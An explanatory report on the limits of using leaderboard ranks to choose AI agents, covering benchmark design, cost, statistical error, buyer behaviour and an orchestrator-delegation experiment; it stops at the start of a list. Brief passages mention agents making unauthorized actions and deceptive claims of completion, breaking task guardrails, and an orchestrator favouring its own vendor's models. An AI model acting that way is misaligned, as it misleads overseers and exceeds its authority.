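# Choosing AI agents by leaderboard rank, and where it fails

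## What does a leaderboard rank measure, and what is being delegated?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models or agents by a score. Models here are large language models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, or correcting a customer's record and then writing to the customer about it. Organizations that want to hand work to AI often start with leaderboards because they are free, while testing every candidate takes time and money. How well a ranking can guide their choice depends on what the score measures, which varies widely between leaderboards.

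### Four kinds of leaderboard

The simplest kind of leaderboard uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software grades by a set rule. In SWE-bench, the agent receives a code repository and a real problem report from the code-sharing site GitHub, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The published score is the percentage of problems solved. The original set has 2,294 problems from 12 Python repositories. Its best-known subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 that human annotators checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. Not everyone who reports a score on SWE-bench Verified uses all 500. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch expects its omission to make a negligible difference.

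An arena ranks models by people's preferences, without an answer key. On the site Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. Since voters may simply like long and well-formatted answers, Arena also developed an adjustment for length, headings, bold type and lists. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall board with 1527 points in the week to November 22, 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site. The digest also notes that the ratings reflect users' preferences and do not test absolute ability.

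Composite indexes merge many tests into one number. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, released by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) on October 27, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). The firm chose to give each category a quarter of the total weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead applies item response theory to more than 50 benchmarks, according to the newsletter datamager. This method comes from school testing. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, so that models that took different tests can share one scale. The units mean little by themselves, but Epoch AI says 7 points is about the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

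Agent leaderboards score work that takes many steps. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers nine benchmarks, ranging from web navigation to scientific programming and customer service, and reports resource use alongside accuracy. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* board, for example, charts how many tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) each agent produced and lets readers change the token prices to see the effect on cost. Another agent leaderboard, tau2-bench, scores how agents deal with a simulated customer.

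These line-ups change. The Intelligence Index included the telecom part of tau2-bench until June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a banking test from the successor benchmark. By early September, a test of office automation had replaced the banking test, according to the firm's front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Such changes affect the results. Between version 4.3 and version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12.

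### What a row in the table stands for

A leaderboard row usually names a model, but a model cannot take an agent test on its own. It needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control software that keep track of the work and turn the model's text into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call the model and scaffold together the system. They count 54 models and 13 scaffolds in HAL's data, though many of the possible pairs are missing.

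The ranked system also includes the model's settings. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index with 58 points when it ran at maximum effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons. At low effort it cost a tenth as much per task but scored 35, one point below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. A firm that picks the top model and then runs it at low effort to save money is therefore not using the system that ranked first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) adds that a row also includes the rule for when the agent stops, its budget, and the mechanism that decides what counts as success.

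SWE-bench has two views of the leaderboard for its Verified set. The default view is useful for comparing models because SWE-bench runs them all in the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which provides little more than a command line. The full board includes whatever systems people submit, however elaborate, so it is more useful for comparing finished products. The scaffold a given firm will use probably isn't in either view, and changing the scaffold can change the order of the models.

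### From task results to a score to a rank

A leaderboard starts with a record of each task, showing whether the agent succeeded, what it did, how long it took and what it cost. Averaging the successes into a score loses some of this information, and sorting the scores into a rank loses more.

A rank doesn't show the size of the gaps between models. Huang uses two leading SWE-bench submissions that scored 0.792 and 0.788, which means they solved 396 and 394 of 500 problems. A table would put them one place apart, but it would do the same if the second had solved only 250 and no other submission had scored in between. In Arena's November table, the top three models were 7 points apart from one another, while the models in places seven to ten were all within 2 points. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead means that voters prefer the higher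 model about 51 times in 100. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, was 37 points ahead of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which shared eighteenth place. With that lead, voters prefer the higher model about 55 times in 100.

A rank is also uncertain, so Arena prints a "rank spread" beside it, showing the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. If someone copies only the rank into a memo, its readers won't see that the order may be due to luck in which votes or tasks were drawn.

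A leaderboard rank also leaves out cost, which is listed in a separate column. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, from November 2026, lists that model as first of 74 on the Intelligence Index and last of 73 on cost, at $26.54 per task. Each task took an average of 44 minutes. In the October results, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the price. For a firm with a hundred thousand routine cases a year, the third-placed model may well be the better buy.

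A composite index also hides which tests a model did well on. In October, no model led all nine tests, and six different models led at least one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth overall but first on AutomationBench-AA, where agents carry out office workflows across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. That test makes up only 5% of the index, though it would be the best evidence for a company that wants this kind of work done. The newsletter Interconnects, whose author works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, similarly argues against averaging across an evaluation suite because the average can conceal one result that differs sharply from the rest.

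Finally, a leaderboard rank may not show how an agent fails. The Artificial Analysis methodology for AutomationBench-AA distinguishes objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which it must not break. An agent gets zero for a task if it breaks any guardrail or if it does no harm but achieves none of the objectives. Giving zero for a broken guardrail is a sensible way to penalize recklessness, but a manager who sees only the average score cannot tell an agent that often achieves nothing from one that often finishes the job but causes damage in the process.

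Some publishers have begun to add information that a rank leaves out. Arena's *Product Changelog* for 2026 lists a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, a measure of task cost for agents, and an index of unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. These additions help readers who look at them, but their definitions can change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that many models moved when Arena redefined its measure of how dependably agents use the command line.

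### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do. Reliability is how consistently, predictably and safely it does its task in the setting where people use it. Most leaderboards measure something close to capability. Two hypothetical agents that take the same 100 tasks illustrate the difference.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, Agent S always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while Agent E has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Artificial Analysis scores most of its tests by average success per attempt, which would give both agents 80. If each agent instead gets four attempts per task and needs only one success, Agent S still scores 80 but Agent E scores nearly 100. If all four attempts must succeed, Agent S scores 80 and Agent E scores 41. The scoring rule alone therefore determines whether the agents tie and, if not, which ranks higher.

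A firm would have to supervise the two agents very differently. Once it knows which 20 tasks Agent S fails, it can give those to a person and let the agent do the rest unchecked. With Agent E it has to check everything, since any task could be among the one in five that the agent fails.

Hardy and colleagues also use "reliability" to describe rankings, asking whether the order would stay the same with new tasks or other scaffolds. A system can behave very consistently while its rank depends heavily on the test conditions. Below, "reliability" means the reliability of a system unless the text says otherwise.

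### The three parts of a delegation decision

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to handle letters about claims. It has to choose a system, the tasks to give it, and the authority that comes with them, such as whether the agent only drafts replies or may also approve payments. It also has to decide how to supervise the agent, which might mean having a clerk read every letter or only one in fifty.

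A rank can help in choosing a system, as evidence of average performance on someone else's mix of tasks. It helps much less in deciding which tasks to delegate, because it compares systems with each other and doesn't show whether any of them does a task well enough. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades agents on whether the maintainer of a software project would accept their changes. When Artificial Analysis ran it in October, the top system scored 46%, so its work fell short more often than not. Scores on narrower tests are closer to what the insurer needs. Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, but warns that they may not apply directly to every use.

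A rank gives almost no information about how much supervision an agent needs. To decide how many letters the clerk should read, the insurer would want to know how often the agent errs, what an error costs, and whether errors come with any warning. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis is unusual in addressing the last of these. It covers models that choose among fixed options and attach a probability to each, and it scores the probability along with the answer. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 99.5 points out of 100. A wrong answer earns 37.5 if the model gave it 50%, and only 9.5 if the model gave it 90%. The firm derives the formula from a supervisor's choice between accepting an answer above some level of confidence and sending the case elsewhere, averaged over all possible levels. However, the models it covers sort and extract information rather than carry out long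 tasks as agents do.

### What a rank correlation does and does not measure

Suppose the insurer sets the other two questions aside and wants only the best system. It then needs to know whether the public order holds on its own tasks. Researchers commonly express the agreement between two orders as a rank correlation, a number from -1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical). The usual version is Spearman's rho. Take the difference d between each agent's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. For n agents without ties,

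rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Here are five agents on a public leaderboard and on a firm's own tasks:

| Agent | Public rank | Rank on the firm's tasks | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two rankings agree strongly over the whole list, with eight of the ten pairs in the same order. But the firm that picks the public leaderboard's winner gets A, even though B is better at the firm's work.

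Rho can also be low when the public winner is the right choice, because it depends on every agent's rank, while a buyer chooses only one agent. If the firm's order had been 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, the squared rank differences would add up to 20 and rho would be exactly 0, even though both lists would have the same winner. A wrong first choice can have even less effect on rho in a longer list. If only the top two of 50 agents trade places, rho is 0.9999.

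Rho also doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice is. If B succeeds on 90% of the firm's cases, A might succeed on 89%, a difference hardly anyone would notice, or on only 60%. Rho is 0.8 either way, so the firm can distinguish the two situations only by the agents' success rates on its own tasks.

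## How much do organizations rely on rankings when they choose?

A ranking's limits matter little to a buyer who barely uses it. Evidence suggests that many organizations use public rankings to shorten the list of candidates, then decide on price, familiarity, recommendations and their own trials. That evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one survey that asked about benchmarks, a few dozen interviews, and records of which models developers use. No published study appears to have measured how much business a model gains by moving up a place.

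### What buyers report

In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks, such as LM Arena (now called Arena), as an "initial filter" when they select models. They compare this to buying ordinary software, where many companies start from the Magic Quadrant, a chart by the research firm Gartner that sorts vendors into four boxes.

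The claim is modest, and in the same passage Wang and colleagues call internal benchmarks, curated test sets and developers' feedback critical for a deeper assessment. One executive said that the company looks at external benchmarks but that "you still need to assess yourself". The survey also found that buyers had come to give security and cost more weight relative to accuracy and reliability, and one executive explained that most models now did most tasks well enough. Companies typically preferred leading models with a strong brand for prominent or demanding applications, but often chose on cost alone for simple internal tasks.

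Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest in Arena, the leaderboard it used as an example. Thirteen days before the survey came out, *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) announced that the firm was a founding investor in the seed round of the company behind Arena. Midha hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of quality for AI. The survey's discussion of benchmarks doesn't mention the investment. The firm profits if other companies believe that buyers consult Arena, though buyers may well consult it as often as the survey implies.

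The firm's next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covered 100 executives at very large companies but reports nothing about benchmarks as a filter, so it doesn't show whether the habit has spread. Of the companies surveyed, 65% preferred established suppliers when those suppliers had a suitable product, because of trust, easier integration and simpler procurement. Many of OpenAI's customers still used older models that they had adopted early and that continued to "work well enough".

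Capability also mattered for some uses. Executives who chose Anthropic for software development and data analysis cited rapid improvements in its models, and 75% of its customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, in production. Executives could have learned of those improvements from a leaderboard, a colleague or a trial, and the published results don't separate the three. 81% of companies were using or testing at least three families of models, so most weren't looking for a single best model. The executives came from a survey vendor's database and had all worked with AI deployments, so they were probably more experienced than the average buyer. Andreessen Horowitz discloses in the survey that it has invested in OpenAI.

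Less experienced buyers may rely more on scores. For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Samson, Gornishka and colleagues interviewed 18 City of Amsterdam employees, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. The staff found existing leaderboards confusing. Even technical employees didn't know common benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and struggled to say what a score would mean for their own project. Yet they said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest scorer and overlook models that might do the job equally well and suit the city better in other ways.

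These two reactions are consistent, because a person who can't interpret a score can still see which score is highest. But the staff were predicting their own behavior, and Samson and colleagues don't say how many of the 18 made this prediction. The city took the prediction seriously enough to replace raw scores with simple ratings in its own overview of models.

A ranking can also help someone defend a choice. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports a user study of a leaderboard whose categories users can weight themselves. One participant planned to agree on priorities with a team, then show the resulting ranking to explain why a model was the best one for them. With an ordinary leaderboard, which isn't weighted by the team's priorities, a manager who wants a defensible choice may favor the top entries because first place is easier to justify than fifth if the project goes wrong.

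*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people combine rankings with other information. It reports interviews with eight computer science researchers (five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers) recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Seven of the eight relied mainly on peers when they chose a model, and one estimated that 90% of choices came from recommendations. All eight expressed distrust of leaderboards, and seven knew that a company can tune a model to do well on a fixed test.

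Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight interviewees still used rankings as "weak priors" to narrow the field. But their coding of the interviews records only three who used leaderboards as a filter, and five who had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Someone who had never looked at a leaderboard can't have used one to narrow the field, so three of eight is the safer figure.

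The eight academics interviewed can't represent corporate buyers, but their answers suggest how a rank might influence people who never see it. A colleague might recommend a model because it came first on a leaderboard, for example, though Sadeghi et al. don't trace where the interviewees' colleagues got their opinions. Pressure from reviewers can have a similar effect. All three language-processing researchers said reviewers expect them to compare their methods with the highest-scoring models, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such expectation.

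### What developers use

Usage records offer a check on what people say. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) in effect compares models' usage with their scores on a public leaderboard. Some of the usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface and publishes how many tokens each model processes. The rest come from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, where the researchers could follow individual firms until June 2025. They measured each model's intelligence by an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ran from 0 to 1 in their data.

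In December 2025, most usage on OpenRouter went to models that scored well below the top. The highest score was above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens came from models that scored roughly 0.6 or less. Developers were moving to better models as these appeared, and the median token came from a model that scored 0.44, up from 0.30 in January.

The journal version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), uses only the OpenRouter data and also finds that no single model dominates across uses. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes a passage from it in which the economists say that firms respond to falling prices both by paying less for the same capability and by upgrading to more capable models. So buyers do care about capability, which leaderboards measure.

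How much developers care about rank depends on the task. In late 2025, the models they used for programming had an average score of 0.51, against 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. A cheap model may translate product descriptions well enough, while a slightly better programming model can save an engineer hours. The chief information officers likewise described matching models to uses. A firm with several kinds of work could therefore sensibly use models from quite different parts of the same ranking.

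Price explains only part of the remaining pattern. At the same measured intelligence, open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. So developers weren't simply buying the highest score per dollar either. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss important differences in capability, or that users may be reluctant to use open-source models because of brand, privacy or customer support.

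Price may matter little when developers choose a model and a lot when they choose where to buy it, which would explain why two estimates of its effect on usage seem to conflict. *State of AI*, by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz (2025), compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open-source model, with the same underlying files, on the same day, and found that a 10% lower price went with about 11% more usage.

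Other factors affect both estimates. OpenRouter's software can select a seller automatically, partly by price, so some of the 11% reflects the software's choices rather than the developers'. The comparison between models can understate the effect of a price cut, because better models tend to cost more and their quality attracts users despite the price.

Familiarity seems to matter as well. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while rivals such as GPT-4o were hardly affected. Developers who liked Claude apparently moved to the next Claude. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, compared the same model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a month later:

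| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $3 | $1.25 |
| Score on the Aider coding benchmark | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| Usage on OpenRouter by mid-April 2025 | Higher | Lower |

A buyer choosing by benchmark score or by price would have picked Gemini. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that the benchmark didn't measure. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because Google at first offered developers only an experimental version with usage limits.

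Customers may also stay because switching models is hard. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a far larger share than in later groups. They think these users found a model that solved a problem no earlier model could, then built their systems around it. Wang and colleagues report in the 2025 survey of chief information officers that agents make switching harder. A company writes pages of instructions and safeguards for one model, and changing one step of a long task can disrupt all the later steps. The ranking at the time a company first chooses a model may therefore have a longer effect than any later change in the ranking.

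Distribution can outweigh all of this. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as a fast and cheap coding model. It partnered with coding apps and subsidized the price, and one popular app, Roo Code, offered the model for free. Within a week the model had a very large share of OpenRouter's usage. Demirer and colleagues found no visible drop in use of the other leading models, so the new model seems mostly to have added to total usage.

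These records are limited evidence about organizations. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and programming makes up nearly half of recent usage. Azure's customers probably include more established companies, but Azure offered a restricted set of models, and more than half of its firms used only one in a given month. Tokens also measure volume, not decisions, so one app that translates millions of messages can outweigh a hundred firms that each chose a model carefully.

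Usage data would also miss rankings being used as a filter, which is how buyers report using them. Suppose a firm considers only the ten highest-ranked models and picks the cheapest one that passes its trial, which ranks eighth. The ranking ruled out hundreds of candidates, but the firm's token usage would suggest that it had ignored the ranking. The low scores of the models in use are therefore compatible with wide use of leaderboards as a filter, though they are evidence against the idea that most usage goes to the top-ranked model.

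### Does the rank itself change the choice?

Even a close match between rank and usage wouldn't show that rank caused the usage. A model that has just reached first place is usually new, so its maker is advertising it and the press is writing about it, and it may also be better. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate whether better models lead to more use, describes the same difficulty, because marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand all coincide with improvements in quality.

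Some people also choose models by popularity. OpenRouter ranks models by tokens used, and Demirer and colleagues call these rankings influential. According to *Model Hubs and Beyond*, a study of 500 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users there frequently choose by download counts, likes or how recent a model is. Where people follow popularity, a model can gain users because it already has many, and its usage would then reflect a popularity ranking rather than a performance ranking.

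To isolate the effect of rank, researchers need a case where the rank changes but the quality doesn't, or where buyers see the same information with and without a ranking. No published study appears to have done this for AI models. Sadeghi and colleagues say future research should study how exposure to leaderboards affects people's choice of model. Economists have found suitable cases in two other markets.

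Devin Pope's *Reacting to Rankings* (2009) examines the hospital rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. The magazine prints a quality score next to each rank, so Pope could study the effect of rank while accounting for the score. Hospitals that moved up attracted more patients. For the average hospital in the sample, changes in rank shifted the number of non-emergency patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, by about 5% from year to year.

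Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith, in *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), studied the same magazine's college rankings. A rise of one place increased applications to a college by about 1%. But when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications, even though readers still had the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks.

This is close to what the Amsterdam staff expected of themselves, and leaderboards share the relevant features. An outside publisher combines many measurements into one number and sorts by it, so readers who can't judge the measurements can still follow the ranking. A model would probably get more attention in first place than in third, even if the two scores were almost the same.

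The hospital and college studies make it likely that rank itself has some effect on which AI models firms choose, but their percentages are a poor guide to its size. A patient can't try two hospitals for the same operation, and a student usually attends one college for years. A firm can test two models on the same hundred letters in an afternoon and keep both, and its security and finance departments also influence the choice. These differences should make rank less important for firms than for patients and students. But distance and insurance limit where a patient can go, while a developer with a simple application may be able to switch models with a small change to the code. That could make demand for models more sensitive to rank, at least until a firm has built a complicated agent around one of them.

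### When an agent does the delegating

Some delegation decisions no longer involve a person. An orchestrator is an agent that can hand parts of its task to other models, and it decides which model gets which part. Researchers can experiment on this decision much more easily than on a company's purchases, because they can change the information the orchestrator is given and rerun the same tasks.

In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from seven vendors. Each model took a turn as orchestrator, and could do all the work itself or send a piece of it to one of the other models by name. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: GAIA, which contains general questions that require research and tools; tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer; and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

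The researchers first ran the models on a fifth of the tasks and recorded how often each succeeded at seven skills, such as finding information or doing calculations. On the remaining tasks, they varied the information the orchestrator got about the helpers. In one condition, it saw only their names. In another, it got profiles that a person had compiled from vendors' descriptions and public leaderboards. A second kind of profile listed the measured success rates, and a third contained summaries by two AI judges that had read the records of the first runs.

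For each delegation, Gao and colleagues identified the main skill the task required at that point and checked whether the orchestrator had picked the model with the highest measured success rate in that skill.

| Information about the helpers | How the orchestrator got it | Delegations to the best helper |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | In its instructions | 48 of 339 (14.2%) |
| Profiles from vendors and public leaderboards | In its instructions, with details on request | 17 of 227 (7.5%) |
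| Summaries by AI judges | In its instructions, with details on request | 36 of 233 (15.5%) |
| Measured success rates | In its instructions, with details on request | 52 of 250 (20.8%) |
| Measured success rates | On request only | 36 of 122 (29.5%) |

Orchestrators picked the best helper about half as often with the public profiles as with names alone. This is the experiment's closest test of choosing by leaderboard, and the result looks bad for that method. But the profiles mixed leaderboard results with vendors' claims and the compiler's notes, and one person wrote all of them. A different compiler, or a bare list of ranks, might have led to other choices. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and many of the delegations came from the same few orchestrators, so the gap is less certain than it appears from the raw counts.

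The measured profiles also had a built-in advantage. Gao and colleagues defined the best helper by the success rates from the first runs, and the measured profiles listed those same rates. An orchestrator with measured profiles could read which helper was best, while one with public profiles had to infer it from other tests. The better result for the measured profiles therefore partly shows that the orchestrators used what they read, but they used it surprisingly little. Even in the best condition, they chose the top helper in fewer than a third of cases.

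Orchestrators also chose better when they had to ask for a profile than when a description was already in their instructions, although the last two rows of the table use the same success rates. Gao and colleagues suggest that supplying a list upfront encourages a model to react to familiar names without reading the details. They also found that orchestrators delegated less often when they had to request profiles, so the remaining delegations may have been easier to get right.

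Better choices of helper didn't lead to better results. On GAIA, orchestrators solved 40.7% of tasks when they had only names, and between 39.3% and 40.8% in the other conditions. None of the differences on any benchmark was statistically distinguishable from zero. One reason is that orchestrators rarely delegated, so a better choice had few chances to change the outcome. With names only, they delegated about 41 times per 100 tasks on GAIA, 17 on BFCL and 2 on tau-bench.

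The effect of profiles also varied widely between orchestrators. Gemini 3 Flash solved 57.1% of the GAIA tasks when it could request measured profiles, up from 40.6% with names alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with every kind of profile than with none. Gao and colleagues estimate that sending every GAIA task to the best helper for its main skill could have raised the average success rate to 67.5%. This is an optimistic upper limit, because it assumes the helper would do as well on the whole task as it had on that skill in the first runs.

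Some orchestrators favored models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 delegated to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this is based on only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro delegated to other Google models less often than expected by chance. A firm that picks an orchestrator from a leaderboard may therefore also get helpers it never compared and a vendor preference that the orchestrator's rank doesn't show.

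## Is the top-ranked agent really better than the next few?

A high rank can attract buyers, so it matters whether the top agent is really better than the next few. In February 2026, two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. The next system scored 78.8%, a difference of two problems out of 500.

### How precise is one score?

A buyer has no interest in these 500 problems for their own sake, since programmers fixed them long ago. They are a sample of the problems an agent might meet, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the usual statistical measure of this uncertainty, the standard error, to AI benchmarks. When an agent either solves a task or fails it,

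standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 79.2% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the score will fall within two standard errors of the agent's true success rate, meaning its rate over all problems of this kind. A score of 79.2% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75.6% to 82.8%.

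This standard error covers luck in which problems ended up in the benchmark and luck in the agent's attempt at each one. An agent may solve a problem once and fail it the next time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the second kind separately. It combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), and ran each combination ten times on all 500 problems. The best and worst runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Even a temperature of zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable, didn't remove the variation. A developer who reports a 2-point improvement from a single run might have got the same result by rerunning the old agent. The best agent in the experiment solved only about 64% of the problems, so the exact ranges may differ for today's leaders.

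### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The difference between two scores is also uncertain. If two agents each had a standard error of 1.8 points and took separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points. One agent would then have to lead by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

But agents on a leaderboard usually take the same test, so an unusually hard set of problems lowers all their scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing two agents task by task, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Only the problems that one agent solves and the other fails help to show which is better.

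Suppose one agent solves 396 of 500 problems and another solves 394. The first solved 42 that the second failed, and the second solved 40 that the first failed, so they disagree on 82. The standard error of the difference is then about √82/500, or 1.8 percentage points, more than four times the lead of 0.4 points. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 82 tosses split evenly only about 9% of the time, so the agents would usually finish at least two problems apart.

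The figure of 82 is invented but realistic. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, a lead on SWE-bench Verified needs to be about 3.6 points, or 18 problems, to meet the 95% standard, compared with 5 points without pairing. A lead of two problems is far too small. Even if two agents had the same result on 498 problems and only the first solved the other two, the evidence would be no stronger than a coin landing heads twice in a row.

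Repeated runs can narrow the uncertainty much further. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, Sida Wang calculates that a model scoring near 50% needs a lead of 11 points if the comparison isn't paired and 8 points if it is. Pairing and averaging over many runs reduces this to 2 to 4 points. For SWE-bench Verified, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. However, extra runs only reduce the uncertainty caused by random variation between attempts. They can show which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 problems, but a different set of 500 could still give a different result.

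### Why first place overstates the winner

So far we have compared two agents chosen in advance. The top agent on a leaderboard is chosen after the scores are in, which introduces a bias even if every score is fair.

Each score can be treated as the agent's true success rate plus luck. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so each agent's score is unbiased. If ten agents all have a true rate of 78%, their scores will still differ by a few points, and the luckiest agent will come first, probably with a score above 78%. On a new set of problems, a different agent would probably come first, and its score would also be too high. The first-place score is therefore too high on average, even though each agent's own score is not. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of a prize tends to win it.

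On a 500-task benchmark, the higher-scoring of two equally good agents would score about 1 point too high on average if their luck were independent, and the top-scorer of ten would score almost 3 points too high. The real effect is usually smaller because the same problems tend to be hard for different agents, so part of their luck is shared and moves all the scores together without changing the order. The effect is also smaller when one agent is much better than the rest, because it would rank first without luck.

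In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulate comparisons between two agents on 500 tasks. When the agents' true success rates were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score averaged 51.5%, about 1.2 points above its true rate, and the weaker agent won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, this overestimate, known as the winner's curse, practically disappeared.

Xu and colleagues call the general effect rank-induced bias. For place k on a benchmark with N tasks, they define it as

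b(k) = the average of (score of the agent in place k − true success rate of that agent),

where the average is over many imaginary draws of N tasks. The winner's curse is b(1). The bias can also be negative, because the lowest-placed of several equally good agents has probably been unlucky and scored below its true rate.

Among equally good agents, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks, and making the benchmark slightly longer would help very little. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement of the first-place score to 1 point, about 2,500 for half a point and about 10,000 for a quarter of a point.

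### Correcting the scores

Nobody knows the agents' true rates, so Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by drawing smaller benchmarks from the existing one. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every agent's result on each task.
2. Rank the agents by their scores on this draw.
3. For the agent in each place, subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
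4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck affects a small draw more than the full benchmark.

The result is the number of points to subtract from the score at each rank. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the gaps on the leaderboard are partly luck, and full-sized draws of 500 tasks would overstate how much of them is real. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true rates were known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction left an error of 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for the same method with full-sized draws.

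Xu and colleagues applied the correction to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 27, 2026, which had 173 entries. The correction lowered the top two agents' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

They also found that the top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and that 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough, because the 0.9 points apply to the leaders of February 2026, and the earlier record holders had probably been lucky too. But the rule of thumb for paired comparisons is stricter and requires a lead of 3.6 points. Small increases can add up to real progress over a year, but a single one is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

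On 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded 1 point on seven of them. These six show the range:

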